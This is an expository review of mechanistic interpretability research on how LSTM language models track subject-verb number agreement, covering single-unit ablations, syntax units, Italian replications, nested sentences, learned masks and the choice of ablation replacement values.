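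These recordings don't show whether the circuit stores the number of the subject or just the number of the first noun, though. The subject is the first noun in all seven types of template sentence, so a circuit that kept the first noun's number until the main verb would pass every test. Linzen and Baroni cite evidence that LSTM language models give too much weight to the number of a sentence's first noun, even when it isn't the subject. Sentences that begin with another noun, such as "near the cars the boy greets the guy", would distinguish the two possibilities.

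The Italian network provides some evidence against the simplest version of this rule. Lakretz and colleagues recorded its most important number unit during sentences that translate as "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows". The unit's activity returned to around zero after "says", and then the unit stored the number of "friend" and held it past "boy". So it can store the number of a later subject once the first verb has gone by. (A rule that stores the first noun after each completed clause would still fit.)

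### How one unit could set the gates

Each gate of a number unit receives a weighted input from every unit in the second layer. Lakretz and colleagues compared these inputs for the forget and input gates, multiplying each weight by the sending unit's highest activity during the NounPP sentences. The connections from unit 1150 were extreme in all four cases. The table gives them as z-scores, the number of standard deviations from the mean.

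| Connection from unit 1150 | To unit 776 | To unit 988 |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | +8.1 | +11.2 |
| Input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

With several hundred normally distributed values, one would expect the most extreme to lie only about three standard deviations out.

To see what such weights could do, suppose that unit 1150 has a weight of +4 to a number unit's forget gate and −4 to its input gate, and that all other inputs to these gates cancel out. A gate's value is the sigmoid of its total input. Between subject and verb, say unit 1150 has an output of 0.8:

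    forget gate = sigmoid(4 × 0.8) = sigmoid(3.2) ≈ 0.96
    input gate = sigmoid(−4 × 0.8) = sigmoid(−3.2) ≈ 0.04

The cell keeps 96% of its old content and takes in 4% of the new. After the verb, unit 1150's output becomes negative. When it reaches −0.8, the cell keeps 4% of the old content and takes in 96% of the new. One unit can therefore use the same two connections to send first a signal to keep the old content and then a signal to update it. Lakretz and colleagues call these signals "remember" and "update" flags.

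Another possible reason the input gate closes late is that the "keep" signal is still weak at "near". The gates there receive unit 1150's output from the previous word, "boy", where the unit's activity has only started to rise.

Some of the number units' behaviour needs a different explanation. Unit 1150's signal follows the subject-verb span whether the subject is singular or plural, so it can't be what opens unit 988's input gate for "boy" but not for "boys". The connectivity analysis covers only the input and forget gates, so it doesn't show what controls the output gate before the verb. The paper also doesn't trace the inputs to unit 1150. If that unit distinguishes a main verb from a verb in a relative clause, some earlier computation must already have distinguished them, and the syntactic processing may happen there.

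The number units are also connected to each other, with positive weights to both the input and forget gates. The weights from unit 776 to unit 988 are more than three standard deviations from the mean. Because an active number unit has a negative output, a positive weight pushes the other unit's gates towards zero, which clears its cell and keeps new content out. After a plural subject, unit 776 would help to keep unit 988 inactive.

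Setting unit 776 to zero removes both its support for plural verbs and its restraint on unit 988, which might then store the number of "car" in "the boys near the car". Part of the 44-point drop in accuracy could therefore come from unit 988 favouring the wrong verb. Ablating both units would test this. If accuracy on these sentences were higher than with only unit 776 ablated, that would mean unit 988 had contributed to the errors.

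### Which parts of the circuit rest on intervention

| Proposed link | Evidence | Tested by intervention? |
|---|---|---|
| 776 and 988 affect the choice of verb | Drop in accuracy without either unit | Yes, one unit at a time |
| 776 and 988 store number until the verb | Recorded gates and cell states | No, but it follows from the LSTM equations |
| 776 and 988 directly favour the matching verb form | Weights to the verbs | No, but it follows from weight × output |
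| The syntax units affect agreement | Drop in accuracy without the group | Yes, but only together |
| 1150 follows the main subject-verb span | Recordings from several constructions | No |
| 1150 sets the gates of 776 and 988 | Weights and matching timing | No |
| 776 and 988 inhibit each other | Weights | No |

The weights from unit 1150 to the gates are weaker evidence than the weights from the number units to the verbs. A number unit's weight and output give its exact direct contribution to a verb's score. But a gate's value depends on the total of all its inputs, and the z-scores compare only single connections, so many small inputs could together outweigh one large one.

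The single-unit sweep, which included unit 1150, also raises doubt about whether both number units depend on it to hold their contents. If they did, ablating it should have lowered accuracy on sentences with singular and plural subjects alike, and done more damage than ablating any other unit. Yet only units 776 and 988 stood out. Lakretz and colleagues give no accuracies for unit 1150, so it may have had a smaller effect.

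Other inputs to the gates could explain this. In the example above, with unit 1150 at zero and no other input to the gates, the forget gate would be at 0.5, and only an eighth of the stored value would remain after three words. But if the other inputs to the forget gate added up to +2, it would be at 0.88 without unit 1150, and about 68% of the value would remain at the verb. That could easily be enough to pick the right form. Unit 1150 could then influence the gates without being necessary for these sentences.

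The group ablation doesn't show how much the other syntax units contribute to agreement, because it removed unit 1150 along with them. Lakretz and colleagues report that these other units had no clear interactions with the number units. Either unit 1150 accounts for most of the group's effect, or the others affect agreement by some route that the paper does not describe. Ablating the other syntax units while leaving unit 1150 intact would help decide between these explanations.

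A more direct test would change unit 1150's output in the middle of a sentence. Making it strongly negative after "the boy near the" should open the input gates at "cars", so that the plural number enters unit 776, unit 988 loses the singular, and the network picks "greet". To check that the effect runs through the proposed connections, one could change only the signal from unit 1150 that reaches those four gates. Linzen and Baroni recount that Giulianelli and colleagues had already intervened on this network's state in 2018, using their number classifier to adjust it, and changed the network's choice of verb.

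Later accounts have tended to treat the circuit as more firmly established than the 2019 paper did. In that paper, Lakretz and colleagues wrote that the connections suggest the network uses syntactic information, and called the "remember" and "update" flags a natural interpretation. A year later, Linzen and Baroni wrote that the network's units "implement a genuine syntax-based rule to track agreement". They also said the number units were linked to a distributed circuit that signals when to store and release number, although only one syntax unit had clear connections to the number units in the 2019 analysis.

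It is also uncertain whether other networks have a counterpart of unit 1150. The 2019 paper reports that its key findings recurred in versions of the model trained from different random starting weights, but does not specify which findings. In the Italian study, Lakretz and colleagues found the same gate pattern in the number units of 19 out of 20 networks, but did not look for syntax units because they lacked suitable resources. They argued that similar units must control the gates there too, because the network handles long-distance agreement correctly.

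## Do other networks and other search methods find such units?

Lakretz and colleagues repeated the single-unit sweep on 20 Italian language models and found that each relies on a few units to carry a plural subject's number past a singular noun. But no unit in these networks matters as much as unit 776 does in the English one, and the units don't all code number in the same way. On the English network, two search methods that don't set units to zero also find 776 and 988. One of these methods also finds several first-layer units, two of them in every run.

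### Twenty Italian networks

The Italian study started with a network that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on about 80 million words of Italian Wikipedia, using the same design as their English one. Lakretz and colleagues then trained 19 more on the same text with the same settings, changing only the random starting weights. They chose Italian partly to avoid the imbalance in English, where plural verb forms are far more common than singular ones. Italian adjectives also agree with the subject in gender, so they could search for gender units too.

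The number sentences follow the NounPP pattern, as in "il ragazzo accanto alla donna conosce" ("the boy next to the woman knows"). In the network from Gulordava and colleagues, unit 815 has the largest effect. Ablating it lowers accuracy from 94% to 75% when the subject is plural and the attractor singular, and from 98% to 95% in the reverse case. Each of the 20 networks has at least one unit whose ablation lowers accuracy to more than 17 standard deviations below the average for all 1,300 ablations. But no single ablation lowers any network's accuracy to chance.

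Lakretz and colleagues therefore ablated units together. Testing every pair and triple would have taken too long, so they ranked the units by their individual effects, then ablated the top one, the top two, and so on up to the top ten. They call this top-k ablation. For plural subjects with a singular attractor, average accuracy fell to chance after two units were ablated, and every network reached chance after at most three. Ablating more units lowered the average to about 10%.

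A network with 10% accuracy on plural subjects picks the singular verb nine times out of ten, so all 20 networks seem to have a singular default like the one Jumelet and colleagues found in the English network. Accuracy stayed higher for singular subjects throughout, as expected with such a default.

Top-k ablation tests only one group of each size, and a different pair of units might do more damage than the top two. Two is therefore an upper limit on the smallest number of units whose removal brings the average network to chance.

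### What recurs and what varies

| | English network | 20 Italian networks |
|---|---|---|
| Can one ablation bring accuracy to about chance? | Yes | No |
| Units ablated to reach chance, plural subject | 1 | 2 on average, 3 at most |
| What the most important unit stores | One number | One number in 12 networks, both in 7 |
| Which number is the default? | Singular | Singular |

The third row adds up to 19 because one Italian network lacked the gate pattern that holds the subject's number until the verb. In seven of the others, one unit stores both singular and plural, and its cell state is positive for one and negative for the other. Unit 815 works this way, with a positive cell state after a plural subject and a negative one after a singular subject.

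Ablation effects can also easily mislead about what a unit encodes. Unit 815 stores singular as reliably as plural, yet ablating it lowers accuracy by 19 percentage points for plural subjects and only 3 for singular ones. Someone with only the ablation results would probably have called it a plural unit.

A unit with the same role appears in 19 of 20 networks, but its number varies: it is unit 815 in one network and a different unit in another. This variation is not meaningful, because the units of a layer are interchangeable before training and the random starting weights determine which one takes on the role.

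The Italian networks also spread number tracking across a few more units. In the network from Gulordava and colleagues, the second-ranked unit also holds plural number across the attractor, but less reliably. The top four units clearly favour one verb form over the other, as measured by weight multiplied by activity just before the verb, and the contributions shrink steadily down the ranking. When several units contribute unequally, removing the best one lowers accuracy, but not to chance.

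All 20 networks have the same design, training text and settings, so the study shows that the sparse mechanism doesn't depend on a particular set of starting weights, but not whether other kinds of network would develop one. Lakretz and colleagues suspect that the gates encourage it. An LSTM gate acts directly on the memory of one unit, so it may be easier for the network to keep a simple feature like number in one place than to coordinate the gates of many units. They didn't test this explanation, which would require a comparison with networks that lack such gates.

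### Gender units, and a network that repeats words

For gender, the test sentences end in an adjective, as in "il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso" ("the boy next to the woman is short"). Average accuracy across the 20 networks dropped sharply after one ablation. After three, it was 56% for masculine subjects with a feminine attractor and 52% for the reverse. Accuracy didn't fall clearly below chance in either case, so these networks have a default number but no default gender. In the network from Gulordava and colleagues, the top gender unit is 1100, which is separate from the number units and stores feminine as positive and masculine as negative.

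It is less clear whether a gender unit stores the gender of the noun or of its article. In *Do LSTMs See Gender?* (Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina, 2022), LSTMs of the same design learned French, in which the singular articles "le" and "la" mark gender but the plural "les" does not. With an attractor of the other gender and the same number, the networks chose the right adjective for 91% of singular subjects and 86% of plural ones. For passive verbs, the figures were 97% and 92%. Sukumaran and colleagues suspect that the networks get some of their information about gender from the article. Italian articles mostly mark gender in the plural as well, so unit 1100 could be storing the gender of "il" as much as that of "ragazzo". Sukumaran and colleagues did no ablations, but they suggest them as a next step. If a unit stores the noun's own gender, ablating it should lower accuracy after "les"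 too.

In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025) also found a few dominant units in an LSTM trained for a quite different task, reproducing a word it receives as a sequence of speech sounds. They ablated 128 units one at a time. Most ablations left the error rate on their test words below 20%, but ablating unit 31 or unit 49 did much more harm. Without unit 49, the network got up to 80% of words wrong. It tended to stop too early, which affected long words most. Dager and colleagues retrained the network from ten other random starts and report that the results were strongly consistent. Because this network is also an LSTM, the result doesn't help decide whether gates are the cause.

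### A prediction about nested sentences

If only a few units can hold a number across an attractor, the network should struggle when a sentence requires it to hold two. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the network has to keep the number of "boy" until "knows" and the number of "farmer" until "watches". The number units store the number of "boy" and close their input gates, so they can't store the number of "farmer". The short-range units do store it, but "fathers" overwrites it before "watches". Lakretz and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would get the inner verb, "watches", wrong and the outer verb, "knows", right, even though "knows" is further from its subject.

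They expected trouble only when the two dependencies overlap and the inner one is long. To test both conditions, they compared four structures, with 4,096 sentences for each. The nested rows of the table give results for the inner verb when the two subjects differ in number.

| Structure | Example, translated | Network's errors | Italian speakers' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, successive | The son says that the boy loves | Near zero | Few |
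| Long, successive | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows | Near zero | Few |
| Short, nested | The son that the boy observes avoids | Under 50% | More than on the outer verb |
| Long, nested | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | Over 50% | Under 50% (p = 0.028) |

The network behaved as predicted. It stayed above chance on the outer verb of the nested sentences, and recordings from unit 815 show that the unit held the outer subject's number past the inner subject and inner verb. The network was wrong more often than right on the inner verb of the long nested sentences, so it must have been using another noun's number.

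The comparison shows which noun caused the extra errors when the two subjects differed in number. All these sentences had a plural attractor, whether or not the subjects agreed in number, so the attractor favoured the wrong inner verb equally often in both groups. The extra errors must therefore have come from the outer subject.

This failure depends on whether any units are free to store a second number, so sparsity alone doesn't imply it. A network with one pair of number units for each clause would be sparse and might succeed. A hundred units that all stored the outer subject's number would still fail on the inner verb. In the Italian network, the second-ranked unit also follows the outer subject, so it doesn't help with the inner one.

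Lakretz and colleagues didn't ablate units on the nested sentences. Based on the circuit, ablating unit 815 should, surprisingly, raise accuracy on the inner verb when the outer subject is plural and both the inner subject and the attractor are singular. In these sentences, unit 815 supports the wrong form of the inner verb, while the short-range units support the right one.

### Italian speakers on the same sentences

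Lakretz and colleagues then asked whether people have a similar limit. They showed 540 sentences to each of 61 Italian-speaking psychology students, one word every half second. A third of the sentences contained a verb with the wrong number, and the students pressed a key when they noticed something wrong. The researchers counted each incorrect verb that a student missed as an error.

Like the network, the students found the inner verb harder than the outer one. When the two subjects differed in number, errors rose more on the inner verb, both in the short nested sentences (p = 0.02) and in the long ones (p = 0.008). But the students did slightly better than chance on the inner verb of the long nested sentences. Making the inner dependency longer also did not significantly increase the effect of a difference in number on their errors, whereas it did in the network.

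The 50% baseline is a less exact measure of chance for people than for the network, which chooses between two verb forms. A student who marked 60% of all sentences as wrong, regardless of their content, would miss only 40% of the violations and appear to beat chance. The claim that people can hold two numbers where the network holds one is the weakest part of the comparison, with a p-value of 0.028.

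Lakretz and colleagues predicted in their 2020 paper that in doubly nested sentences, which have three verbs in a row, the middle verb would be the hardest to make agree with its subject. The long-range units would handle agreement for the outermost verb and the short-range units for the innermost, leaving no units for the middle one.

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies* cites evidence that the limit does not just reflect how rare such sentences are in Wikipedia. The evidence comes from a companion study, *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?* (2021), which trained six types of recurrent network on an artificial language. All six could handle dependencies longer than any they had seen in training. Although the training sentences were nested up to five levels deep, a sparse mechanism emerged there too, and the networks still failed on deeper nesting.

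### The same sentences in English

The English results fit the prediction less well. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested the English LSTM on sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are". The LSTM did worse than chance on the inner verb ("holds") when the inner subject ("man") differed in number from both other nouns, whether that subject was singular or plural. In these sentences the outer subject ("keys") and the attractor ("cabinets") both favour the wrong verb form, so either could have caused the errors.

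In the short nested sentences, the English LSTM made more errors on the outer verb than on the inner one, while the Italian network made more on the inner verb. The English LSTM's error rate on the outer verb was over 20% in every condition.

The same paper tested four sizes of GPT-2, a transformer language model from 2019. The models made almost no errors on the inner verb of the short sentences, but once three words like "near the cabinets" were added, they did worse than chance when the inner subject was singular and the other nouns were plural. Transformers have no LSTM cells for the outer subject to occupy, so a network can evidently fail in this way for other reasons. The LSTM's failure is therefore only modest evidence for Lakretz and colleagues' explanation of it.

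### Learning which units to change

A sweep has to fix in advance how many units to ablate at once and what value to give them. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, learned both from data. They studied the English network again, looking for the smallest set of units that could switch its prediction to the other verb form.

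Their method gives each unit a mask value m, which is 1 if the method overrides the unit and 0 if it leaves it alone, and a replacement value b. The unit's output h becomes

    (1 − m) · h + m · b

The method adjusts m and b over 11,000 training sentences to reduce the sum of three terms:

    P(preferred form) / P(other form)  +  λ · (units overridden − limit)  +  disturbance

The preferred form is the verb form that the intact network gives the higher probability. If it gives "greet" a probability of 0.020 and "greets" 0.005, the ratio starts at 4, and the intervention succeeds once the ratio falls below 1. The middle term penalises large sets of units, and training adjusts the penalty λ until the set is within the limit. The last term compares the altered network's predictions with the original ones at every word, and is larger the more they differ. Its purpose is to exclude units that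 also have other functions.

Training makes small adjustments, but a mask value that must be either 0 or 1 can't change by a small amount. De Cao and colleagues therefore let each mask value vary randomly between 0 and 1 during training, often taking the value of exactly 0, and rounded it at the end. This took half an hour, while a standard trial-and-error method took 3.6 to 5.2 hours and selected more units.

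Across three runs, overriding an average of 3.3 units at every word, as a sweep does, was enough to flip 99.3% of the network's choices. A larger set of 25 runs selected the following units.

| Unit | Layer | Runs that selected it | Value under "Singular" | Value under "Plural" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 776 | 2 | 100% | −1.00 | 0.52 |
| 988 | 2 | 44% | 0.19 | −1.00 |
| 79 | 1 | 100% | −0.05 | 0.53 |
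| 498 | 1 | 100% | 0.53 | −0.32 |
| 630 | 1 | 56% | 0.43 | −0.36 |
| 224 | 1 | 32% | −0.67 | 0.48 |

De Cao and colleagues don't define the "Singular" and "Plural" columns, but the columns make sense if they name the number the intervention starts from, so that "Singular" lists the values that turn a singular verb into a plural one. They almost certainly don't name the verb form the intervention produces, though that is the natural reading. Lakretz and colleagues found in 2019 that units 776 (plural) and 988 (singular) each store their own number as a negative value. Setting unit 776 to −1.00 therefore favours a plural verb, yet this value appears under "Singular". Likewise, the value that puts unit 988 fully into its singular state appears under "Plural".

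On this reading, the method turns a plural verb into a singular one by setting unit 776 to 0.52, well past the value of around zero that the unit normally has after a singular subject. The learned value actively counteracts the plural signal rather than just removing it, and may be an activation the unit rarely reaches by itself.

### Why the sweep did not find the first-layer units

The 2019 sweep tested every unit in the network, including units 79 and 498, and found that neither of those two was needed. De Cao and colleagues take the additional units as a sign that the sweep lacked an efficient way to search, but the two methods also use different criteria. The sweep identifies units the network can't do without, while the learned mask identifies units that can change the network's answer.

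Suppose five first-layer units each output 0.5 after a plural subject and −0.5 after a singular one, and the second layer adds them up. After a plural subject the total is 2.5. Setting one unit to zero leaves 2.0, and setting two to zero leaves 1.5, so the total still indicates a plural subject. Setting two of them to −1 gives 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which indicates a singular subject, so changing two units can reverse the signal even though the network doesn't need either one.

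The same reasoning explains why a selection rate of 44% doesn't mean unit 988 is unimportant. The method searches for a small set of units that works, and leaves out any unit whose function another can perform. The rates for 988 and 630 add up to 100%, as they would if each run had selected exactly one of them, but the paper doesn't report which units were selected together.

Changing units only at the subject shows more clearly what the first-layer units do. In this version, changing an average of five units flipped 88.8% of choices. All the selected units were in the first layer, and units 79, 93, 498 and 630 appeared in all ten of the runs that De Cao and colleagues list. Neither 776 nor 988 appeared, as expected, because overriding their output at one word leaves their cell states intact. Changing a first-layer unit's output, however, can alter what is stored in the second layer's cells.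 De Cao and colleagues suggest that these first-layer units start the memory for number, which seems right.

They also trained five networks with different starting weights and ran this version of the search on each. The search needed 4.7 units on average and flipped 88.7% of choices, so small sets of influential units recur across English-language networks too.

The evidence that these units do nothing else is weaker. Adding the disturbance penalty barely changed the number of units or the success rate, and De Cao and colleagues conclude that specialised neurons handle number. But the penalty reduced the measured disturbance from 0.208 to 0.075 when they overrode units at every word. The method also measures disturbance on the agreement sentences, so it provides little evidence about what unit 79 might do in ordinary text.

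De Cao and colleagues ran the same search on pronouns, in sentences where a profession such as "economist" leads the network to predict "he" or "she". About three units were again enough to reverse the choice every time, and none of them were among the units found for number. The grammatical gender of Italian nouns is a different kind of gender, but it also depends on different units from number.

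### Tracing influence from the subject to the verb

Lu and colleagues had already searched the English network with a method that leaves the units running. It measures how much the correct verb form's lead changes as the subject's word vector moves from number-neutral to singular or plural. Calculus then divides this change among all the routes through the network:

    influence of a route = product of the sensitivities of its steps
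    total influence = sum over all routes

If the subject affects unit A with a sensitivity of 0.5 and A affects the lead with a sensitivity of 2, that route contributes 1. A second route with sensitivities of 0.1 and −1 contributes −0.1, and the total is 0.9. (Lu and colleagues average these products over many points between the neutral vector and the actual one, because the sensitivities change along the way.)

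They treated each gate or cell state of a whole layer as one step in a route. This gives 16 routes when the verb directly follows the subject, 6,946 in NounPP sentences and 41,561 in NounPPAdv sentences. The same route had the largest positive influence in all three sentence types. It enters the first layer's cell state at the subject, passes to the second layer's cell state at the same word, stays there until just before the verb, and then goes to the output. For singular subjects, its share of the positive influence was 47% when the verb directly followed the subject, 10% in NounPP sentences and 7% in NounPPAdv sentences. For plural subjects, the shares were 33%, 5% and 3%.

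Five per cent is a lot for one route among thousands, but it doesn't show whether the route is enough on its own. To test this, Lu and colleagues kept the new content that entered the cells at the subject and replaced the other gates and candidate values with their averages. Accuracy on NounPP sentences was 70%, compared with 87% for the intact network. When they instead averaged out only the new content at the subject, accuracy fell to 51%. It was 77% and 66% in the two conditions where the second noun had the same number as the subject, but 36% and 24% in the two where it didn't. Without the subject's contribution, the network mostly made the verb agree with the second noun.

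All NounPP sentences have the same word order, so the average value of a gate at each position already reflects where the subject and the attractor are. The 70% therefore isn't evidence that the network can work without controlling its gates.

Within the second layer, this route runs most strongly through units 776 and 988. Lu and colleagues could also trace the attractor's influence, which an ablation lasting the whole sentence cannot separate from the subject's. It takes the same kind of route, partly through the same two units, where it works against the correct verb. In "the boy near the cars", unit 776 was among the 6% of units through which "cars" worked most strongly against the correct verb. The number units' input gates therefore do let in a little of the attractor's number.

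Lu and colleagues did not break down the first-layer part of the route by unit. Units 79 and 498 are obvious candidates, since they are in that layer and changing them at the subject helps flip the verb. Recording unit 776's cell state while overriding those two units at the subject would show whether they supply the grammatical number it stores.

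## What should take the place of the removed activation?

Every ablation has to replace the unit's output with some value, because the parts of the network that receive that output still need a number. Lakretz and colleagues used zero, which is also roughly what unit 776 outputs after a singular subject. Zeroing unit 776 after a plural subject may therefore signal "singular" to the rest of the network rather than only removing "plural".

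### The usual replacement values

Here u(x) is a unit's activation on input x, X′ is an input drawn at random, and x* is an input that differs from x only in the property under study.

| Method | Value written | What the value still contains |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing from any input |
| Mean | average of u(X′) over a reference set | Whatever the reference inputs have in common |
| Resample | u(X′), with a new random X′ each time | The same, plus the details of X′ |
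| Counterfactual | u(x*) | Everything that x and x* share |
| Optimal | the constant a* that disturbs the network's predictions least | Nothing specific to x |

(Some researchers instead add random noise, which blurs information without fully removing it.)

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) points out that zeroing a transformer component is the same as deleting it, because components add their outputs to a running total. Using the mean instead puts a constant in the component's place. The same argument applies to an LSTM unit, whose output reaches other units only through weighted sums, so zero is the right replacement for testing what happens when the unit is cut out of the network. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) objects that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral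 value for the rest of the network.

The information that mean ablation removes depends on the reference set. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain that mean and resample ablation delete what varies across the set and preserve what is constant. If a unit has the same value before every verb, replacing it with its mean over sentences cut off just before the verb preserves the signal that a verb is due, while replacing it with zero removes that signal. But if the reference set contained only sentences with plural subjects, the mean of unit 776 would be its plural value, and ablating it would look harmless.

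In counterfactual ablation, the replacement activation comes from a partner sentence. If the partner's subject always has the opposite number, the replacement still encodes the original subject's number, but reversed, so accuracy could fall towards 0% instead of 50%. Choosing the partner's number at random avoids this.

### A unit that never changes

Suppose a unit u equals 5 on every input, and the next layer computes ReLU(u − 4), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

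    intact:  ReLU(5 − 4) = 1
    zero:    ReLU(0 − 4) = 0
    mean:    ReLU(5 − 4) = 1

A unit that has the same nonzero activation on every input carries no information about the input, but setting it to zero can still change the network's output. Replacing the activation with its mean leaves the output unchanged, because the mean is the value the unit already had.

Replacing an activation with its mean can also mislead. Suppose another unit equals +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, and the next layer squares it. The square is always 1, so it never matters which of the two values the unit has. Mean ablation sets the unit to 0, a value it never takes, and so changes the square to 0 and produces an effect. Resampling correctly produces none, because it replaces the unit's value with +1 or −1.

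Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, show that the mean is the best constant under two conditions. The network's output must be a linear function of the unit, with coefficients that don't depend on the unit's value, and error must be measured by squared distance. An output that depends on the square of the unit fails the first condition, and most networks are far from linear.

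### Deleting information and inserting false information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement value can do damage. It can delete information about the input that the network was using, or it can insert wrong information, which they call spoofing. A spoofed value may make the network treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the information in other components and produce a state that never occurred in training.

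They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has only two inputs, x and x′, and depends entirely on one component to tell them apart. It gives the probabilities (1, 0) for x and (0, 1) for x′. If the component's information were removed, a reasonable prediction would be (0.5, 0.5). The loss, measured by how far the predictions are from the original ones, would be log 2, about 0.69. If the experimenter instead runs x with the component's value from x′, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong answer, and the loss is infinite.

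Both interventions remove the correct value. Only the loss of 0.69 measures what the component's information was worth.

### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson propose choosing the value that keeps spoofing as small as possible. Let M(x) be the intact network's prediction, M(x; a) its prediction with a written into the component, and L a measure of the difference between two predictions. The loss gap for a constant a is

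    g(a) = average over inputs X of L( M(X; a), M(X) )

and optimal ablation writes the constant a* for which g(a) is smallest.

No method whose replacement value is independent of the input can have a smaller loss gap. The proof is short:

1. Let A be the value another method writes. It may be fixed, as in zero ablation, or random, as in resampling.
2. Consider only the cases in which A happens to equal some value a. Because A is independent of the input, the inputs in these cases follow the same distribution as all inputs, so the average loss is g(a).
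3. The method's overall loss gap is therefore the average of g(A) over the values it writes.
4. An average can't be lower than the smallest value it could include, which is g(a*).

The second step fails for counterfactual ablation because the written value depends on the input. The cases with A = a therefore include only some of the inputs.

Li and Janson conclude that when a method produces a larger loss gap than optimal ablation, the excess comes entirely from spoofing. The constant a* contains no more information about the current input than zero or a resampled value does, so missing information can't explain the excess.

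There is usually no formula for a*, but an optimiser can search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in networks, starts from the component's mean and adjusts the value for up to 1,000 training steps, stopping early if the loss on held-out examples no longer improves. For a single LSTM unit, whose output is one number between −1 and 1, trying a few dozen values would be enough.

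### How far apart the methods are on GPT-2

Li and Janson compared the methods on the smallest GPT-2 model, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". They ablated 156 components one at a time: 144 attention heads, which carry information from one word position to another, and 12 feed-forward blocks, which process each position by itself. Each component outputs many numbers, so ablating one is a much larger change than silencing one unit.

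| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

By Li and Janson's argument, about 89% of the damage that zero ablation measures for the median component comes from the zero itself. The last column shows that the choice of replacement also changes which components look important. They use counterfactual ablation as the reference here because a partner sentence that shares most of its words with the original is less likely to produce conflicting signals. It is an imperfect reference, because it nearly agrees with optimal ablation for the median component but has an average loss gap more than eight times as large.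 It must therefore do far more damage than optimal ablation in a minority of components.

### What optimal ablation leaves open

Optimal ablation doesn't remove all spoofing. If every value of a component carries definite information about the input, no constant can represent "unknown", and even a* will give the network false information on some inputs.

Li and Janson accept that a* might achieve a low loss by activating a mechanism that the intact network doesn't use for the task, though they think a network is unlikely to have many such spare mechanisms for a complex task. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that this risk applies to interventions in general, because common methods push activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless, but it sometimes triggers hidden pathways. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026)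 notes that real networks have no ground truth for telling these cases apart, because nobody knows in advance which interventions work for the right reason.

The constant also depends on the test set. If nine in ten sentences have plural subjects, the best constant for a number unit will probably be close to its plural value, and the unit will look less important than it is. Searching for a separate constant within each condition would be even worse, because the number of the subject never varies within a condition. The proof covers only the loss that the search minimises, so another constant could still give higher accuracy on the number agreement task.

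One alternative is to train with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero so that the network learns to treat zero as a missing signal. Li and Janson point out that this produces a different network from the one under study, and that dropout tends to make a network store the same information in several places, which makes functions harder to locate.

### What zero means for units 776 and 988

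An LSTM unit's output always lies between −1 and 1. It is zero when the cell state is zero, and close to zero when the output gate is nearly closed. Zero is therefore an ordinary output for an LSTM unit, though not for the unit that always equals 5, but it can still convey information to the rest of the network.

Lakretz and colleagues call units 776 and 988 "uni-polar" and the Italian unit 815, which stores both numbers with opposite signs, "bi-polar". Zero means something different in the two designs, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers a scale that makes the difference easy to see. It treats every ablation as a displacement and measures it against the distance between an input and its counterfactual partner. For a single unit, this becomes

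    dose = (value written − value on this sentence)
           / (value on the partner − value on this sentence)

A dose of 0 leaves the unit unchanged, and a dose of 1 gives it the value it would have if the subject had the other grammatical number. Suppose unit 776 outputs −0.8 after plural subjects and 0 after singular ones, while unit 815 outputs 0.8 after plural subjects and −0.8 after singular ones.

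| Unit and replacement | Dose, plural subject | Dose, singular subject |
|---|---|---|
| 776, zero | 1 | 0 |
| 776, mean (−0.4) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 815, zero (also its mean) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Zeroing unit 776 gives the network the full signal for a singular subject when the subject is plural, and has no effect when the subject is singular. In Li and Janson's terms, this is spoofing as well as deletion.

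Another replacement value could give a different result. Suppose unit 776 adds 2 to the lead of "greet" over "greets" after a plural subject and nothing after a singular one, so its mean activation adds 1. Suppose also that the rest of the network favours "greets" in both test sentences, by 0.5 in "the boys near the car" and by an amount that depends on how strongly unit 988 signals the singular in "the boy near the cars". The table gives the lead of "greet", which should be positive in the first sentence and negative in the second.

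| Unit 776 | "the boys near the car" | "the boy near the cars", weak 988 | "the boy near the cars", strong 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.5 (right) | −0.5 (right) | −2 (right) |
| Zero | −0.5 (wrong) | −0.5 (right) | −2 (right) |
| Mean | 0.5 (right) | 0.5 (wrong) | −1 (right) |

If unit 988 is weak, replacing unit 776's activation with its mean instead of zero moves all the damage from the plural sentence to the singular one, and someone who had used the mean might have called 776 the singular unit. If unit 988 is strong, using the mean does no damage, because the network can tell singular from plural from unit 988 alone as long as unit 776 stays at a suitable constant. Zero ablation gives the same result in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

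The number-specific effects in the 2019 paper could therefore be partly an artefact of setting activations to zero. The units' selectivity is not an artefact of this choice, because it also appears in recordings of their gates and cell states, which involve no ablation. It is unclear how much of the 44-point drop without unit 776 comes from lost information and how much from a false singular signal. A few dozen evaluations would be enough to test this directly, by replacing the unit's activation with a range of constants between −1 and 1 and measuring accuracy on sentences with singular and plural subjects together. If no constant kept accuracy high for both, the network would need the information in unit 776.

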